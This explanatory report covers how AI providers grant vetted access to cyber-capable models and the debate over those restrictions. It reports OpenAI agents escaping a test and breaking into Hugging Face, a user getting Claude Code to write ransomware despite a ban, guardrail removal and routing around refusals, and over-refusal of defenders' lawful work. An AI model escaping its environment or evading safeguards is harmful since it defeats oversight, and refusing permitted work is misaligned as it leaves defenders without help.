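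Red Team Access already requires phishing-resistant login, and organisations using the Claude Console, where developers manage their accounts, must also turn off API keys. Applicants also declare that they run background checks, control the devices their testers use and restrict outgoing network traffic. Specialized Access adds a single company-wide login and malware protection on managed devices. Anthropic enforces some of this directly by keeping a Console workspace inactive until its settings comply, but it has only the organisation's declaration for background checks.

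Because the automated safeguards block less for approved users, the providers rely more on monitoring use afterwards. Anthropic requires CVP members to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse, but exempts organisations that already use Fable or Mythos without retention. OpenAI handles retention separately from Daybreak membership, and joining does not exempt an organisation from it. In April, OpenAI warned that its permissive models might not be available for uses it could not observe, particularly through other companies' platforms, where it knows less about the user and the purpose.

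Approval normally lets a company use the model for its own security work but not pass the access on to customers. Anthropic considers separate applications from firms that want to offer a managed service, in which the firm's own staff operate the model and review the results, and the client receives only the finished product, such as a report or repaired code. It also accepts applications for defensive products whose users cannot direct the model or see its raw output. It does not yet allow products in which customers write their own prompts to a model with loosened safeguards.

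Many approved users notice no difference at first because someone still has to turn on their access. In Daybreak, an administrator must enable it for particular people or projects, and users of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, must then switch on reduced refusals themselves. On Anthropic's Enterprise plan and in its Console, an administrator assigns the CVP tier to a role or workspace. Individual and Team plans get Defense Access automatically, and on a Team plan it applies to every user, including people who do no security work.

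The extra step lets an organisation keep loosened safeguards away from its public chatbot and from employees who don't need them. But if a Console organisation exceeds its user limit for Red Team or Specialized Access, every workspace loses CVP access until the number comes down. Every administrator counts towards the limit.

OpenAI acknowledged in August that models with reduced safeguards could cause harm through misuse and also through misalignment, which means pursuing something their users did not intend. It encouraged Codex users to turn on a mode that reviews actions needing special permissions before they run, and advised security teams to keep the models away from sensitive live systems and the open internet. It did not make these precautions a condition of access.

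### Three applicants who want to test a flaw

An independent bug hunter, a regional hospital's security team and a penetration-testing firm might each find a possible flaw and want to know whether an attacker could exploit it.

The bug hunter can apply to Anthropic for Defense Access with a paid plan, photo ID and a description of the work. Help Net Security reports that individual researchers with a record of reporting vulnerabilities may qualify, and a public bug bounty profile can speed up the review. Anthropic counts independent bounty work as internal use if the hunter follows the bounty programme's rules. Defense Access covers validating a flaw, but Anthropic lists exploit development under Red Team Access, which the hunter can't have. Although validation sometimes takes little more than a small test case, confirming how dangerous the FreeBSD flaw was took several hours of exploit writing,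 and a request like that might well be blocked.

OpenAI would consider the hunter for Blue after an identity check, provided the account had a hardware key. Judging by the React example, a hunter with Blue could reproduce some flaws on a private copy of the software, but the model would probably refuse to work on a live address or on a flaw that required a long chain of exploits. OpenAI's newest models also keep their standard safeguards under Blue.

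The hospital has an easier case, because it wants to test a system it runs itself. ENTER.CO's *Claude ciberseguridad* lists regional hospitals among the organisations that can apply for Defense Access. The hospital would have to verify its registration details and the identity of the person applying, describe its security work, and attest that it has the required login and key controls. It could then give its whole security team access, since the tier has no default user limit.

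To write full exploits with Claude, the hospital would need its own red team. It would have to supply the evidence Anthropic asks of any in-house team, plus its listing in an official register for its sector. Many regional hospitals hire outside testers instead, in which case Anthropic says the testing firm should apply. With OpenAI, the hospital would normally start with Blue, and as an organisation it could also ask for Red. Health systems are among the frontline defenders OpenAI wants to help, so the hospital might get some of the access at a reduced price.

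The penetration-testing firm belongs in Anthropic's Red Team tier. An established firm can qualify with one strong proof, such as an accreditation in its own name. A smaller firm without such proof needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with offensive security certificates, and a recent test report, contract extract or client reference. Approval covers only members of the team named in the application. To use Claude for its clients, the firm must then register the work as a managed service. Anthropic aims to review that registration in about a week.

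With OpenAI, the firm would apply for Red. OpenAI allows members to test systems they don't own if they have explicit authorisation, but does not let them extend Daybreak to customers. It directs firms with customer-facing work to a separate partner programme, which includes the testing companies NCC Group and SpecterOps. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) says access to the model stays with the partner, which agrees the limits of each job with the client and reviews the findings before anyone acts on them.

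The access tiers disadvantage independent bug hunters most. Someone who has reported dozens of serious flaws under their own name cannot apply for Red Team Access, while a year-old firm with two certified testers and one client reference can. The rule exists because an organisation can supervise its testers and control their devices in ways that a person working alone can't. But it makes access to the upper tiers depend as much on institutional standing as on a record of good work, even though independent researchers find many of the flaws that companies later fix.

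### What approval never unlocks

Anthropic prohibits some activity in every tier, including mass destruction of data or devices, attacks that knock services offline, physical damage, extortion and election interference. It also prohibits any request with a stated malicious intent, though a careful attacker would not state one. In Red Team Access, the classifiers still block actions such as deploying ransomware in real time. An organisation with Specialized Access may test a power grid's defences with the owner's permission, but may not damage the grid. Approval does not change safeguards outside cybersecurity, such as those on biology.

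Approved defenders will still run into some mistaken blocks. Anthropic warns that its classifiers may interrupt permitted work in any tier, and OpenAI says some safeguards can apply even with Red. Before members can tell whether an unexpected block is a classifier mistake, they have to check that they are using the right account and that an administrator has turned on their access.

In May, OpenAI said its safeguards would continue to block credential theft, among other malicious activities, for approved defenders. In August it published an example in which GPT-5.6-Cyber agreed to write a tool that gets past the prompts protecting a Mac's stored passwords and decrypts Chrome's cookies. A red team may need such a tool to show a client what an intruder could take, but an intruder could use it to take over someone's accounts. So at Red, OpenAI still forbids credential theft but will supply a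 technique for it, and relies on vetting and monitoring to keep thieves from getting the tool.

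## The case for giving the strongest models to selected organisations first

Vetting lets a provider loosen safeguards for thousands of defenders, but each approved account is one more that a thief could steal or an insider could misuse. A provider can start by giving its strongest model only to organisations whose software or services many others depend on. The main argument for doing so is that if these organisations search their software before attackers have a similar model, they can repair the flaws they find before anyone exploits them.

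The argument assumes that other developers will soon build equally capable models. When Anthropic announced Project Glasswing in April 2026, it warned that the abilities of Claude Mythos Preview would soon spread to people who might not use them safely. In June, Anthropic estimated that many other AI companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and could release them without safeguards against misuse.

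Widely used software also contains serious flaws that people have missed for decades. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a component that many programs use to handle video, although automated tests had reached the faulty line five million times without catching it. Anthropic picked these examples, but outsiders can check some of them. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, traced the OpenBSD repair to a patch of 25 March and found that the surrounding code was 27 years old.

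An attacker with an equally strong model could find the same flaws, but a single repair by the maintainers protects everyone who installs it. A few dozen well-chosen organisations can therefore protect a very large number of people, which is a reason to start with them instead of whichever honest defenders apply first.

Google and OpenAI also describe a limited period in which defenders can get ahead. Flynn (2026), writing for Google in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, says early access gives trusted defenders a "vital adaptation window". OpenAI calls this period a "defender's window" and cites the shortage of time as a reason to approve many defenders quickly. In August, it said it wanted to equip trusted defenders "everywhere" before attackers used AI at scale.

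### What a head start depends on

A head start helps defenders only if it lasts longer than a repair takes. Suppose a maintainer finds a flaw one month after getting access, releases a patch a month later, and most users install it within another two months. If attackers get a comparable model after six months, most users will already have the patch, but if they get one after one month, the maintainer will have only just found the flaw.

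Rivals caught up quickly in 2026. One month after the Glasswing launch, Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 was nearly as good as Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting flaws, which fits the results from AISI's simulated network. In September, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber scored 86.2% on CyberGym, a test of spotting vulnerabilities in C and C++ code, compared with 83.8% for Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE.

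But OpenAI and Google also restricted their most permissive cyber models, so attackers did not automatically gain anything when a second or third company caught up. The defenders' head start ends when attackers can use such a model freely, whether through a jailbreak, a stolen account or an open-weight release. This may happen long after a rival catches up, or before, if someone gets past the first company's controls.

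Maintainers must also fix flaws about as fast as the model finds them, or the list of known but unfixed flaws will grow. In June, Anthropic acknowledged that the bottleneck was now verifying, disclosing and patching vulnerabilities. Some open-source maintainers were under strain before Glasswing began. Willison quotes Daniel Stenberg of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, who was spending "hours per day" on security reports, many of them really good.

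The argument also requires that few secrets leak, because such a list is worth stealing. In April, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash for many of the unpatched flaws it had found. A hash is a short code computed from a document. It doesn't reveal the contents, but it lets the company prove later that it had the document on that date. Hashing keeps the details out of what a company publishes, but it doesn't prevent accidental leaks or theft. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access* that a draft Anthropic blog post about Mythos accidentally became public in March. Patches also reveal the flaws they fix, as the FreeBSD case showed.

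All these conditions are hard to meet together. A larger programme can search more software and write more patches, but more people then know about unfixed flaws and more accounts need protection. A longer head start gives members more time to make repairs, but it also leaves defenders outside the programme without the model for longer.

### How Project Glasswing worked

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Glasswing with eleven partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. It also gave Mythos Preview to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could scan open-source code as well as their own, so a company could look for flaws in components it used but had not written.

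Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, which it expected to cover substantial use during the preview. Afterwards, members would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. The company also donated $4 million to open-source security organisations, including $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. Individual maintainers could ask for access through a separate programme, Claude for Open Source.

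Anthropic expected members to search source code, test compiled programs, secure individual devices and carry out penetration tests. These tasks went well beyond code review and required a model that would do offensive work. In return for access, Anthropic wanted members to share lessons with each other as far as they could. It promised to report publicly within 90 days on the lessons and the repairs it could disclose.

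In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, once each had met its security requirements. Many worked in industries with few members in the first group, such as power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Many others were companies or non-profits whose code other organisations rely on. Anthropic chose members for whom a successful attack on their software would be catastrophic. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

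This choice follows from the head-start argument, because a fix by a widely used vendor reaches many customers. It also leaves most defenders waiting. Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need the most advanced cyber tools, but Glasswing had about 200 members at the time. The rest would benefit only indirectly, by installing the patches that members produced.

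Membership may also have had commercial value. Nolan reports that shares of seven security companies fell 5% to 11% after news of Mythos leaked in March, because investors feared that such models would reduce demand for existing products. Two of the seven, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, became launch partners the following month. Anthropic discussed the expansion with the US government and others, but Anthropic, a private company, was still deciding which competing firms would get the model. In April it had suggested that an independent body might eventually be better suited to run such projects.

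Anthropic had a commercial interest too. Willison, a software developer with no role in the programme, remarked that calling a model too dangerous to release is "a great way to build buzz". He still thought the caution was justified, partly because maintainers he trusted had begun to receive many genuine AI-written reports. He accepted having to wait so that trusted teams could start first.

### Why Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to everyone

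In April, Anthropic said it had no plans to release Mythos Preview to everyone and would first try out new safeguards on an Opus model, where a failure would do less harm. On 2 June, it said that a general release of a model this capable needed highly robust safeguards, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. The safeguards had to be strong enough to stop attackers and precise enough to let defenders work.

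Later that month, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. The two decisions are consistent, because Anthropic had strengthened Fable 5's safeguards by making them much less precise. Penetration testers and exploit developers still needed Mythos, so Glasswing continued until Anthropic merged it into the Cyber Verification Program in October.

Anthropic also began putting more of its support into repairs. In August, it announced a $35 million fund in Claude credits for organisations that help open-source maintainers. The grants are for patching current flaws in widely used projects, automating that work in ways other projects can copy, and making software resistant to whole classes of attack. The fund addresses the patching bottleneck more directly than giving another company the ability to find flaws, though credits do not give volunteer maintainers more time to review the patches Claude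 writes.

### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI also gives some approved defenders access first. In May, it offered a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted defenders responsible for critical infrastructure. On 5 November, it released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of its general model GPT-6 Astra trained to find flaws, test how attackers could exploit them and help repair them. OpenAI rated it "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its framework for assessing dangerous capabilities. It had rated its previous cyber model "High".

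Only selected Daybreak Red customers could use GPT-6 Cyber at first, even though every customer in that tier had already passed vetting. OpenAI opened the older GPT-5.6-Cyber to all Red customers on launch day and plans to give them GPT-6 Cyber over the following weeks, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating*.

*OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model built to keep vulnerability research* (Riley, 2026) reports that, by default, API requests must come from networks OpenAI has approved, so a thief who copied a customer's key could not simply use it from another computer. Critical infrastructure defenders have their own group within Daybreak Red. OpenAI also gave more organisations and individual researchers early access to Astra through Daybreak Blue.

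OpenAI added monitoring for actions the user has not authorised and for emerging threats. It also strengthened its protection against stolen credentials and its checks for high-risk requests, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), drawing on CyberScoop's reporting, also reports stricter identity requirements and more frequent check-ins with OpenAI when a request involves high-risk behaviour. OpenAI had reason to monitor the model as well as its users, because in July its own agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. It trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within authorised targets.

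Tests with Dragos, a company that secures industrial systems, help to explain the extra care over infrastructure. Dragos put a model in a mock power plant with almost no instructions. The model identified the devices in the plant's control system and found two unknown flaws in software for managing protective relays, which trip circuit breakers when something goes wrong. The flaws exposed the relays' settings and the logic for tripping the breakers. An operator would want to know about such flaws early, but a saboteur could use the same information to plan a blackout. OpenAI refined its safeguards after the tests, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026).

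It is less clear how much ability OpenAI is holding back. Riley reports that Irregular, a security lab that tested GPT-6 Cyber, found it broadly comparable to Astra but better at long tasks with many steps. ETV Bharat reports that GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks in a test of remote exploits, while Astra under Daybreak Blue refused them all. The first group of customers therefore mainly gained a model that would carry out tasks Astra refused, along with better performance on long attacks. Someone who got past Astra's safeguards would already have much of the same ability.

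A few weeks is also a short head start for repairing software, though it may be long enough for OpenAI to see whether its monitoring works with a small number of customers. OpenAI's own researchers used the model to look for flaws in Firefox and the Linux kernel before any customer had it. They sent Mozilla evidence, repeatable tests and proposed patches, and Mozilla began making repairs soon afterwards. A provider willing to pay for such searches can give maintainers a head start without letting anyone outside use the model.

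### Google's Fairwind Program

Google first held back a specialised model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, in July. Two of its security leaders said in a statement quoted by Quartz (2026) that the restriction would give "frontline defenders a head start". In Google's test on V8, a program that runs JavaScript, the specialised model found 55 confirmed vulnerabilities and the ordinary Gemini 3.5 Flash found 47. The specialised model found some flaws that no other model in the test did, but its lead over the ordinary one in the number of confirmed vulnerabilities was modest.

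In September, Google set up the Fairwind Program for its next cyber model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber. The programme began with more than 650 partners, over three times as many as Glasswing had in June. It gives priority to governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technology companies whose products many others use. Google checks each applicant's security history and record of ethical conduct. According to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, partners may give access only to their internal cybersecurity, incident response or penetration-testing teams, must track what employees do with it, and may not share or sell it. Applications go through Google Cloud, so defenders who use another cloud provider have an extra step before applying.

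On 30 September, Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, a general-purpose model, and gave it to Fairwind's defenders first. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026) reports that these defenders and Google's own teams were to get a version without cyber guardrails. Google said it would use early testers' feedback to adjust the safeguards on the public version. BOL News' *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks* quotes a post by Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, who wrote that models this capable required "a phased approach".

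The restricted phase lasted about two weeks. Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users* reports that those groups then got access to Argon. Google also said it would open Fairwind to hundreds more partners. Two weeks is useful for testing safeguards but leaves little time to fix vulnerable software. At the September launch, Google said Argon had found a critical flaw, missed by earlier frontier models, in software that hospitals use worldwide. It did not name the software or say whether anyone had patched it. Hospitals also have to test and install any patch. Most of the defenders' lead must therefore come from keeping the version without guardrails inside Fairwind after the public release, which works only if the public version's safeguards hold.

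### Findings and patches without control of the model

A provider can help more organisations by giving them the results of a model's work without letting them direct the model. Since 21 August, Claude Security has used Mythos to do this for customers on Claude's Enterprise plan. It previously ran on public models such as Opus 4.8. An administrator turns the product on, and a user selects a code repository. Mythos scans the code and returns a list of flaws, each with its type, a severity rating, a measure of confidence and a suggested fix. The user can then make the fix in Claude Code with any model the organisation already has. A person must review and approve every patch.

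Anthropic is also working with security companies that want to build Mythos into their own products. A hospital might use such a product to sort alerts without an Anthropic account. The product gives the model a fixed task in the background and passes on only the result, such as an alert or a patch. Anthropic says it and its partners also check that the model stays within that task.

OpenAI's partner programme, which began in June, similarly allowed security vendors to use GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access in what they sell, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). Until then, approved organisations had mainly used OpenAI's cyber models on systems they owned or had permission to test. Google offers its repair tool, CodeMender, to any Google Cloud customer, but outside Fairwind it runs on publicly available models.

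The risk is lower because an attacker usually needs to steer the model. Someone turning a flaw into an intrusion has to choose a target, ask for an exploit, see why it fails and ask for changes. A user of Claude Security cannot give Mythos these instructions, or keep rewording a forbidden request until one version gets past the safeguards.

Some risk remains, because a description of an unpatched flaw can help an attacker even without an exploit. Anthropic intends customers to scan code they own, but a dishonest customer could load a copy of someone else's program, read the list of flaws and write the exploits by hand or with a less restricted model. Enterprise customers are at least paying organisations whose accounts Anthropic can close.

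Defenders also lose the uses that depend on directing the model themselves. A penetration tester needs to probe a running network, where the weakness may be a reused password or a badly configured server that doesn't appear in any source code. A red team has to change its plan as the organisation responds. An analyst studying new malware uses each answer to decide what to ask next. Specialised products can cover only the parts of this work that their makers planned for.

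Even when a scan of source code finds a flaw, the user may not know how urgently to fix it. Finding out can take a working exploit, as it did with the FreeBSD flaw, and a Claude Security user cannot ask Mythos for one. A hospital that buys its software may not have the source code to scan, so it would depend on the vendor to run the scan and send out a patch.

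## The case that restrictions hurt defenders more than attackers

Defenders who follow a provider's rules face refusals, application forms and waiting, while attackers can break the rules or use a model that has none. In *The safety penalty* (2026), David J. Bianco of Cisco Talos, the network company Cisco's security research group, argues that restrictions therefore burden defenders but not attackers. Whenever a model refuses to take apart a piece of malware or explain a working exploit, an analyst has to do the job by hand and may not have time during an attack.

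Critics who make this case usually argue that mistaken blocks interrupt lawful work, that attackers can switch to open-weight models, that vetting favours large and well-connected organisations, and that a private company should not decide who may defend themselves well. These claims are independent of each other, and providers have better replies to some than to others.

### Lawful work that safeguards interrupt

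Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, examined 2,390 exchanges with AI models from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which students defend live systems against professional red teams. The data contained only defenders' requests, so every refusal was a false block. The models refused outright in 12.2% of the exchanges. The rate was 43.8% for hardening systems against attack, 34.3% for malware analysis and 18.9% for incident response. It was zero for reading logs, which rarely involves attack vocabulary. Requests with words such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell" were 2.72 times as likely to be refused, even when the students said they were defenders or that the system was a training exercise.

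Campbell published these figures in March 2026, before Anthropic added cyber classifiers to its Opus models, so they don't describe current products. Since an attacker can also claim to be a defender, the result supports checking identity outside the conversation more than it supports dropping the safeguards.

Two people who encountered Anthropic's new classifiers that spring went through such a check. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Graham Helton (2026) describes asking Claude Code about new settings for git hooks, scripts that run automatically when a programmer does something such as saving a change. He was looking for patterns that might interest a red team. Claude Code blocked the request and gave him a link to the Cyber Verification Program, which approved him a few days later.

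A researcher who runs a one-person security practice called AppSec Santa asked Claude Code to explain a worm that had spread through a hijacked password tool. The worm searched infected machines for login tokens, including those for Claude Code itself. Claude refused. The researcher applied to the verified access programme at noon, was approved at 3:27 that afternoon, asked the same question again and got a full technical answer. The researcher still thinks the original block was right.

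Verification answers the complaint about false blocks for defenders who can wait. In October, Anthropic aimed to respond to applications within seven business days, and it has since set a target of two days for Defense Access. But two days is too long for a team that discovers the restriction during an attack. According to Bianco, this happened to Hugging Face in July, after OpenAI's agents had broken into its systems. The cloud model that Hugging Face normally used refused to help with the forensic work, and the company lost time switching to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. Hosting such models is part of Hugging Face's business, and Bianco doubts that most organisations could have switched at all. Approval in advance might have prevented the delay, but an organisation has to know beforehand that it will need it.

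Blocks are harder to defend when they stop work that Anthropic means to allow everyone to do. In *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), Herman Õunapuu, a product engineer who blogs as techtipsy, describes asking Claude Code in November for easy security improvements to his own product. It found an oversight that needed a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. Anthropic's rules let every user patch known problems, so this looks like a classifier mistake.

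Õunapuu didn't apply for verification. He objected to the wait, to handing over his ID, to the data retention rules and to the chance that Anthropic would turn him down. He overstates the retention problem, because organisations with a retention exemption for Fable or Mythos can keep it inside the programme. But his main complaint stands, because he should not have had to ask for special access to fix an ordinary bug. Anthropic reports fewer blocks for Fable 5.2, which is the right kind of response if the decline continues.

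When someone publishes an exploit for software he uses, Õunapuu also wants to know whether an attacker could adapt it to his service. Fable blocks exploit writing on purpose, so he would need approval for this task even if the classifiers made no mistakes.

OpenAI has conceded that refusals also hampered people it had already approved. Security researchers told the company that GPT-5.5-Cyber, its most permissive model until August, kept refusing their requests. That model completed only 57.3% of the advanced requests in OpenAI's own test. Its successor completed 95.0%, which largely resolves the problem for Daybreak Red customers if the test resembles their work, but doesn't help Blue users.

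### Attackers can choose a model that does not refuse

According to The Vanguard USA, TechCrunch reported in November that some security researchers who use Blue say its limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. Removing the guardrails, called abliteration, means altering a downloaded model so that it no longer refuses requests. Bianco thinks most attackers don't need to do this because they can pick a model, such as GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, that already has far fewer restrictions. He says that after the leading providers banned state-sponsored groups, those groups moved to models they host themselves.

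Bianco also argues that defenders have less reason than before to tolerate closed models' refusals. Those models used to be far better at reasoning and writing code, but he believes open-weight models have now made up most of the difference, while the newest closed models refuse more.

Õunapuu's experience supports this argument for simple flaws. After Claude refused to continue, he used GLM 5.3 through a European hosting service. It showed that the flaw was real, helped him fix it and checked the fix. An attacker could have asked GLM the same questions, so Claude's refusal kept nothing from attackers.

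But if an open-weight model is good enough for the attacker, a defender can use it too, as Õunapuu did. Restrictions therefore hurt defenders more only if defenders find it harder to switch models. Bianco says most security teams lack the hardware and specialists to run their own model. Many attackers lack them too, and both sides can rent a hosted model. A more convincing difference is that a criminal can switch without approval, while a hospital or bank may need legal and security reviews before it sends confidential data to a new supplier.

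The argument is weaker where closed models remain clearly ahead of open-weight ones. There, a safeguard that holds denies attackers capabilities they cannot get elsewhere, though it also denies them to unapproved defenders. The benefit of keeping these capabilities from attackers depends on how far open-weight models trail on difficult attacks.

Other evidence from Cisco Talos suggests that attackers have not all moved to open-weight models. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) describes traces that hackers accidentally exposed online, including their prompt histories from Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Hackers of all skill levels mostly used closed models and easily got past the guardrails. If attackers can easily evade the safeguards on closed models, those safeguards still mostly burden honest users. The sample is also limited to hackers careless enough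 to expose their logs, and a group that runs its own model privately would be less likely to leave such logs.

Safeguards might still stop people who give up at the first refusal. The security writer Bruce Schneier argues in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that long professional training usually instils a moral code along with the skill, which is why so few doctors are murderers. AI gives the ability to people without that training. If he is right, stopping amateurs is worthwhile even when professional criminals can switch to other models. But renting an open-weight model, as Õunapuu did, takes little skill, so amateurs could switch too.

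The providers largely accept that capable open-weight models are coming. OpenAI gives this as a reason to equip defenders quickly, and Anthropic's July rule on finding vulnerabilities tried to block only what widely available models could not do. That rule addresses the critics' argument, but Anthropic did not extend it to exploits, which Fable blocks even where a freely available model could write them. OpenAI has made no comparable concession to the researchers who complained about Blue.

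### Who gets through the vetting

Organisations had already spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview when the company released Fable 5 in June, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*. Security companies had long competed on talent, data and infrastructure, and now they were also competing for access to models. Axios described Anthropic and OpenAI as a new centre of power, whose decisions could determine which security firms found more flaws or built better products. It added that selective access let the two companies make money from dangerous abilities while keeping them from criminals, at a time when both were considering a stock market listing.

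A large company with contacts at Anthropic has an advantage when access depends on lobbying. Both providers have since opened applications and published their requirements, which answers much of this objection for the lower tiers. AppSec Santa gained access without contacts or staff. Its author suspected that early applicants succeeded because they had published work under an organisation's name. If so, many capable people who secure their employer's systems but publish nothing would have been excluded. Defense Access now requires no published work from individuals.

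The reply fails at the upper tiers because individuals still cannot apply for Anthropic's Red Team Access or OpenAI's Daybreak Red. Small testing firms can apply to Anthropic but must join a long queue.

Organisations that Anthropic chose for Project Glasswing also keep an advantage over newcomers to Specialized Access, because they skip the long review, at least for the models they already use. Their place in that tier comes from a selection Anthropic made before publishing any criteria.

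Other obstacles depend on which cloud platform a defender uses. On Amazon Bedrock, a service through which many companies buy AI models, Anthropic offers the verification programme only to organisations with a data retention exemption, because Bedrock does not yet support human review of automated safety flags. On other companies' cloud platforms, access to Mythos starts about five business days after approval. These obstacles unintentionally favour large firms, because a small team tied to one cloud supplier has fewer ways around them.

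Both providers also subsidise defenders. OpenAI invites local governments, community banks, nonprofits, operators of critical infrastructure and open-source maintainers to register for its $1 billion of subsidised Daybreak access. Anthropic's $35 million fund gives credits for work on open-source security. These subsidies help defenders who could not afford the models, but they don't loosen the models' safeguards, so a model may still refuse to write a working exploit for a volunteer maintainer with free credits.

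### Who should decide

Even if vetting were faster and fairer, a company would still decide who gets access. Õunapuu objects to having to ask at all. He writes that he can buy a kitchen knife without showing his passport, although a knife can also hurt someone. The comparison ignores scale, because a person with a knife cannot attack thousands of strangers in other countries at once. Õunapuu also suspects that Anthropic wants to provoke regulation that will hold back its competitors before it goes public, but he gives no evidence.

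Bianco accepts that models need safeguards, but wants the organisation that uses a model to set them, which he calls "operational sovereignty". Otherwise, a provider can change its policy or update the model, and a security team's procedures may stop working overnight. Anthropic's terms give some ground for this worry, because the company may narrow or withdraw access to the verification programme at any time, in its "sole discretion", if it sees activity that violates its policies.

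Bianco suggests several ways for defenders to regain control. They could run a model on their own hardware, or rent a service that runs a model of their choice without adding refusals. They could also keep a closed model for most work and automatically send refused requests to a less restricted one. His most ambitious idea is for the members of an industry to jointly pay for and govern a shared model. He admits that hardware can take months to obtain, and that during an industry-wide attack every member would need the shared model at once. The members would also have to agree on who may use it and for what, so they would face many of the questions that Anthropic and OpenAI face now.

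OpenAI agrees with part of the objection in principle. It said in April that it did not want to decide centrally who gets to defend themselves, and OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) describes the company's aim as helping to "democratize" software patching. Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually run projects like Glasswing. But each company still sets its own criteria and approves its own applicants, and a defender whom Anthropic rejects can only reapply or try another provider.

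Helton compares AI companies' vetting of users to banking. Banks must verify their customers' identities, learn their normal activity and examine risky customers more closely. Private companies often vet people for public purposes, but the law imposes these duties on banks, while AI companies largely write their own rules. Helton cannot tell whether Anthropic vets people out of concern for safety or to protect itself from lawsuits when a customer commits a crime.

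Defenders might not be happy with a government making the decision either. After the US government restricted Fable 5 in June, dozens of prominent security leaders warned that the administration might weaken the country's defences, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, said it had set a precedent that American models "can't do defensive security research". The government still has a role in Anthropic's top tier, and Anthropic says it is working with officials to make more organisations eligible in the United States and abroad. A foreign company that tests power grids may therefore depend on both Anthropic and the US government for access.

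### The worry that vetting is too loose

Helton complained about a false block, but he also thought the programme let too much through. His approval email said he still could not use Claude to write ransomware. He tried it with Opus 4.7 and, by his account, Claude Code wrote it. He concluded that the ban was closer to a suggestion than a security control, and that the verification process "wasn't exactly robust".

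His test is evidence of a flaw in the ban on ransomware more than in the vetting, because Anthropic had not approved an impostor and its safeguards should have stopped ransomware whoever asked for it. Within days, the same system was too strict with Helton's question about git settings and too lax with a request that Anthropic prohibits for everyone. This is one person's account from the programme's first weeks, and Anthropic has since introduced separate tiers and required more evidence for offensive work.

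Anthropic approved AppSec Santa in under four hours, which raises a similar doubt. The speed helped an honest researcher who had a worm to analyse, but it left Anthropic little time to detect a dishonest applicant. More thorough checks would take longer and require more proof, which a bank's security department can supply more easily than a volunteer maintainer.

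## How providers decide what every user gets

Most of these complaints are about which work a provider opens to any user and which work needs approval. OpenAI and Anthropic both consider how capable the model is, how much harm an activity could do and how useful it is to defenders. They also consider whether they can check that a user has permission, and whether the user directs the model or only receives its results. These considerations often conflict, because defenders most want the models that most need restrictions. OpenAI has written that it can't rely on restricting knowledge or on vetted access alone, because cybersecurity touches almost every field.

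### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI rates its most capable models against levels it defined in advance. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers abilities that could lead to "severe harm", meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI sets these levels in three areas: cybersecurity, biological and chemical weapons, and AI that speeds up AI research.

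OpenAI classes a model's cyber capability as High if the model removes bottlenecks to carrying out cyber operations at scale. Such a model might automate a whole operation against reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in real operations. OpenAI worries that models at this level could greatly increase the number of attacks of a familiar kind.

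A model can reach the Critical level in two ways. One is to find unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working exploits of every severity for them, all without human intervention. (A hardened system has been deliberately made difficult to attack.) The other is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal. OpenAI fears that a single person with such a model could hack military or industrial systems, or OpenAI itself.

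If a model is rated High, OpenAI must have strong safeguards against misuse before releasing it, and must protect the model with tighter security. It must also guard against misalignment before its staff use the model on a large scale. If a model is rated Critical, the safeguards must be in place during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The 2025 text required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified the safeguards and security a Critical model would need.

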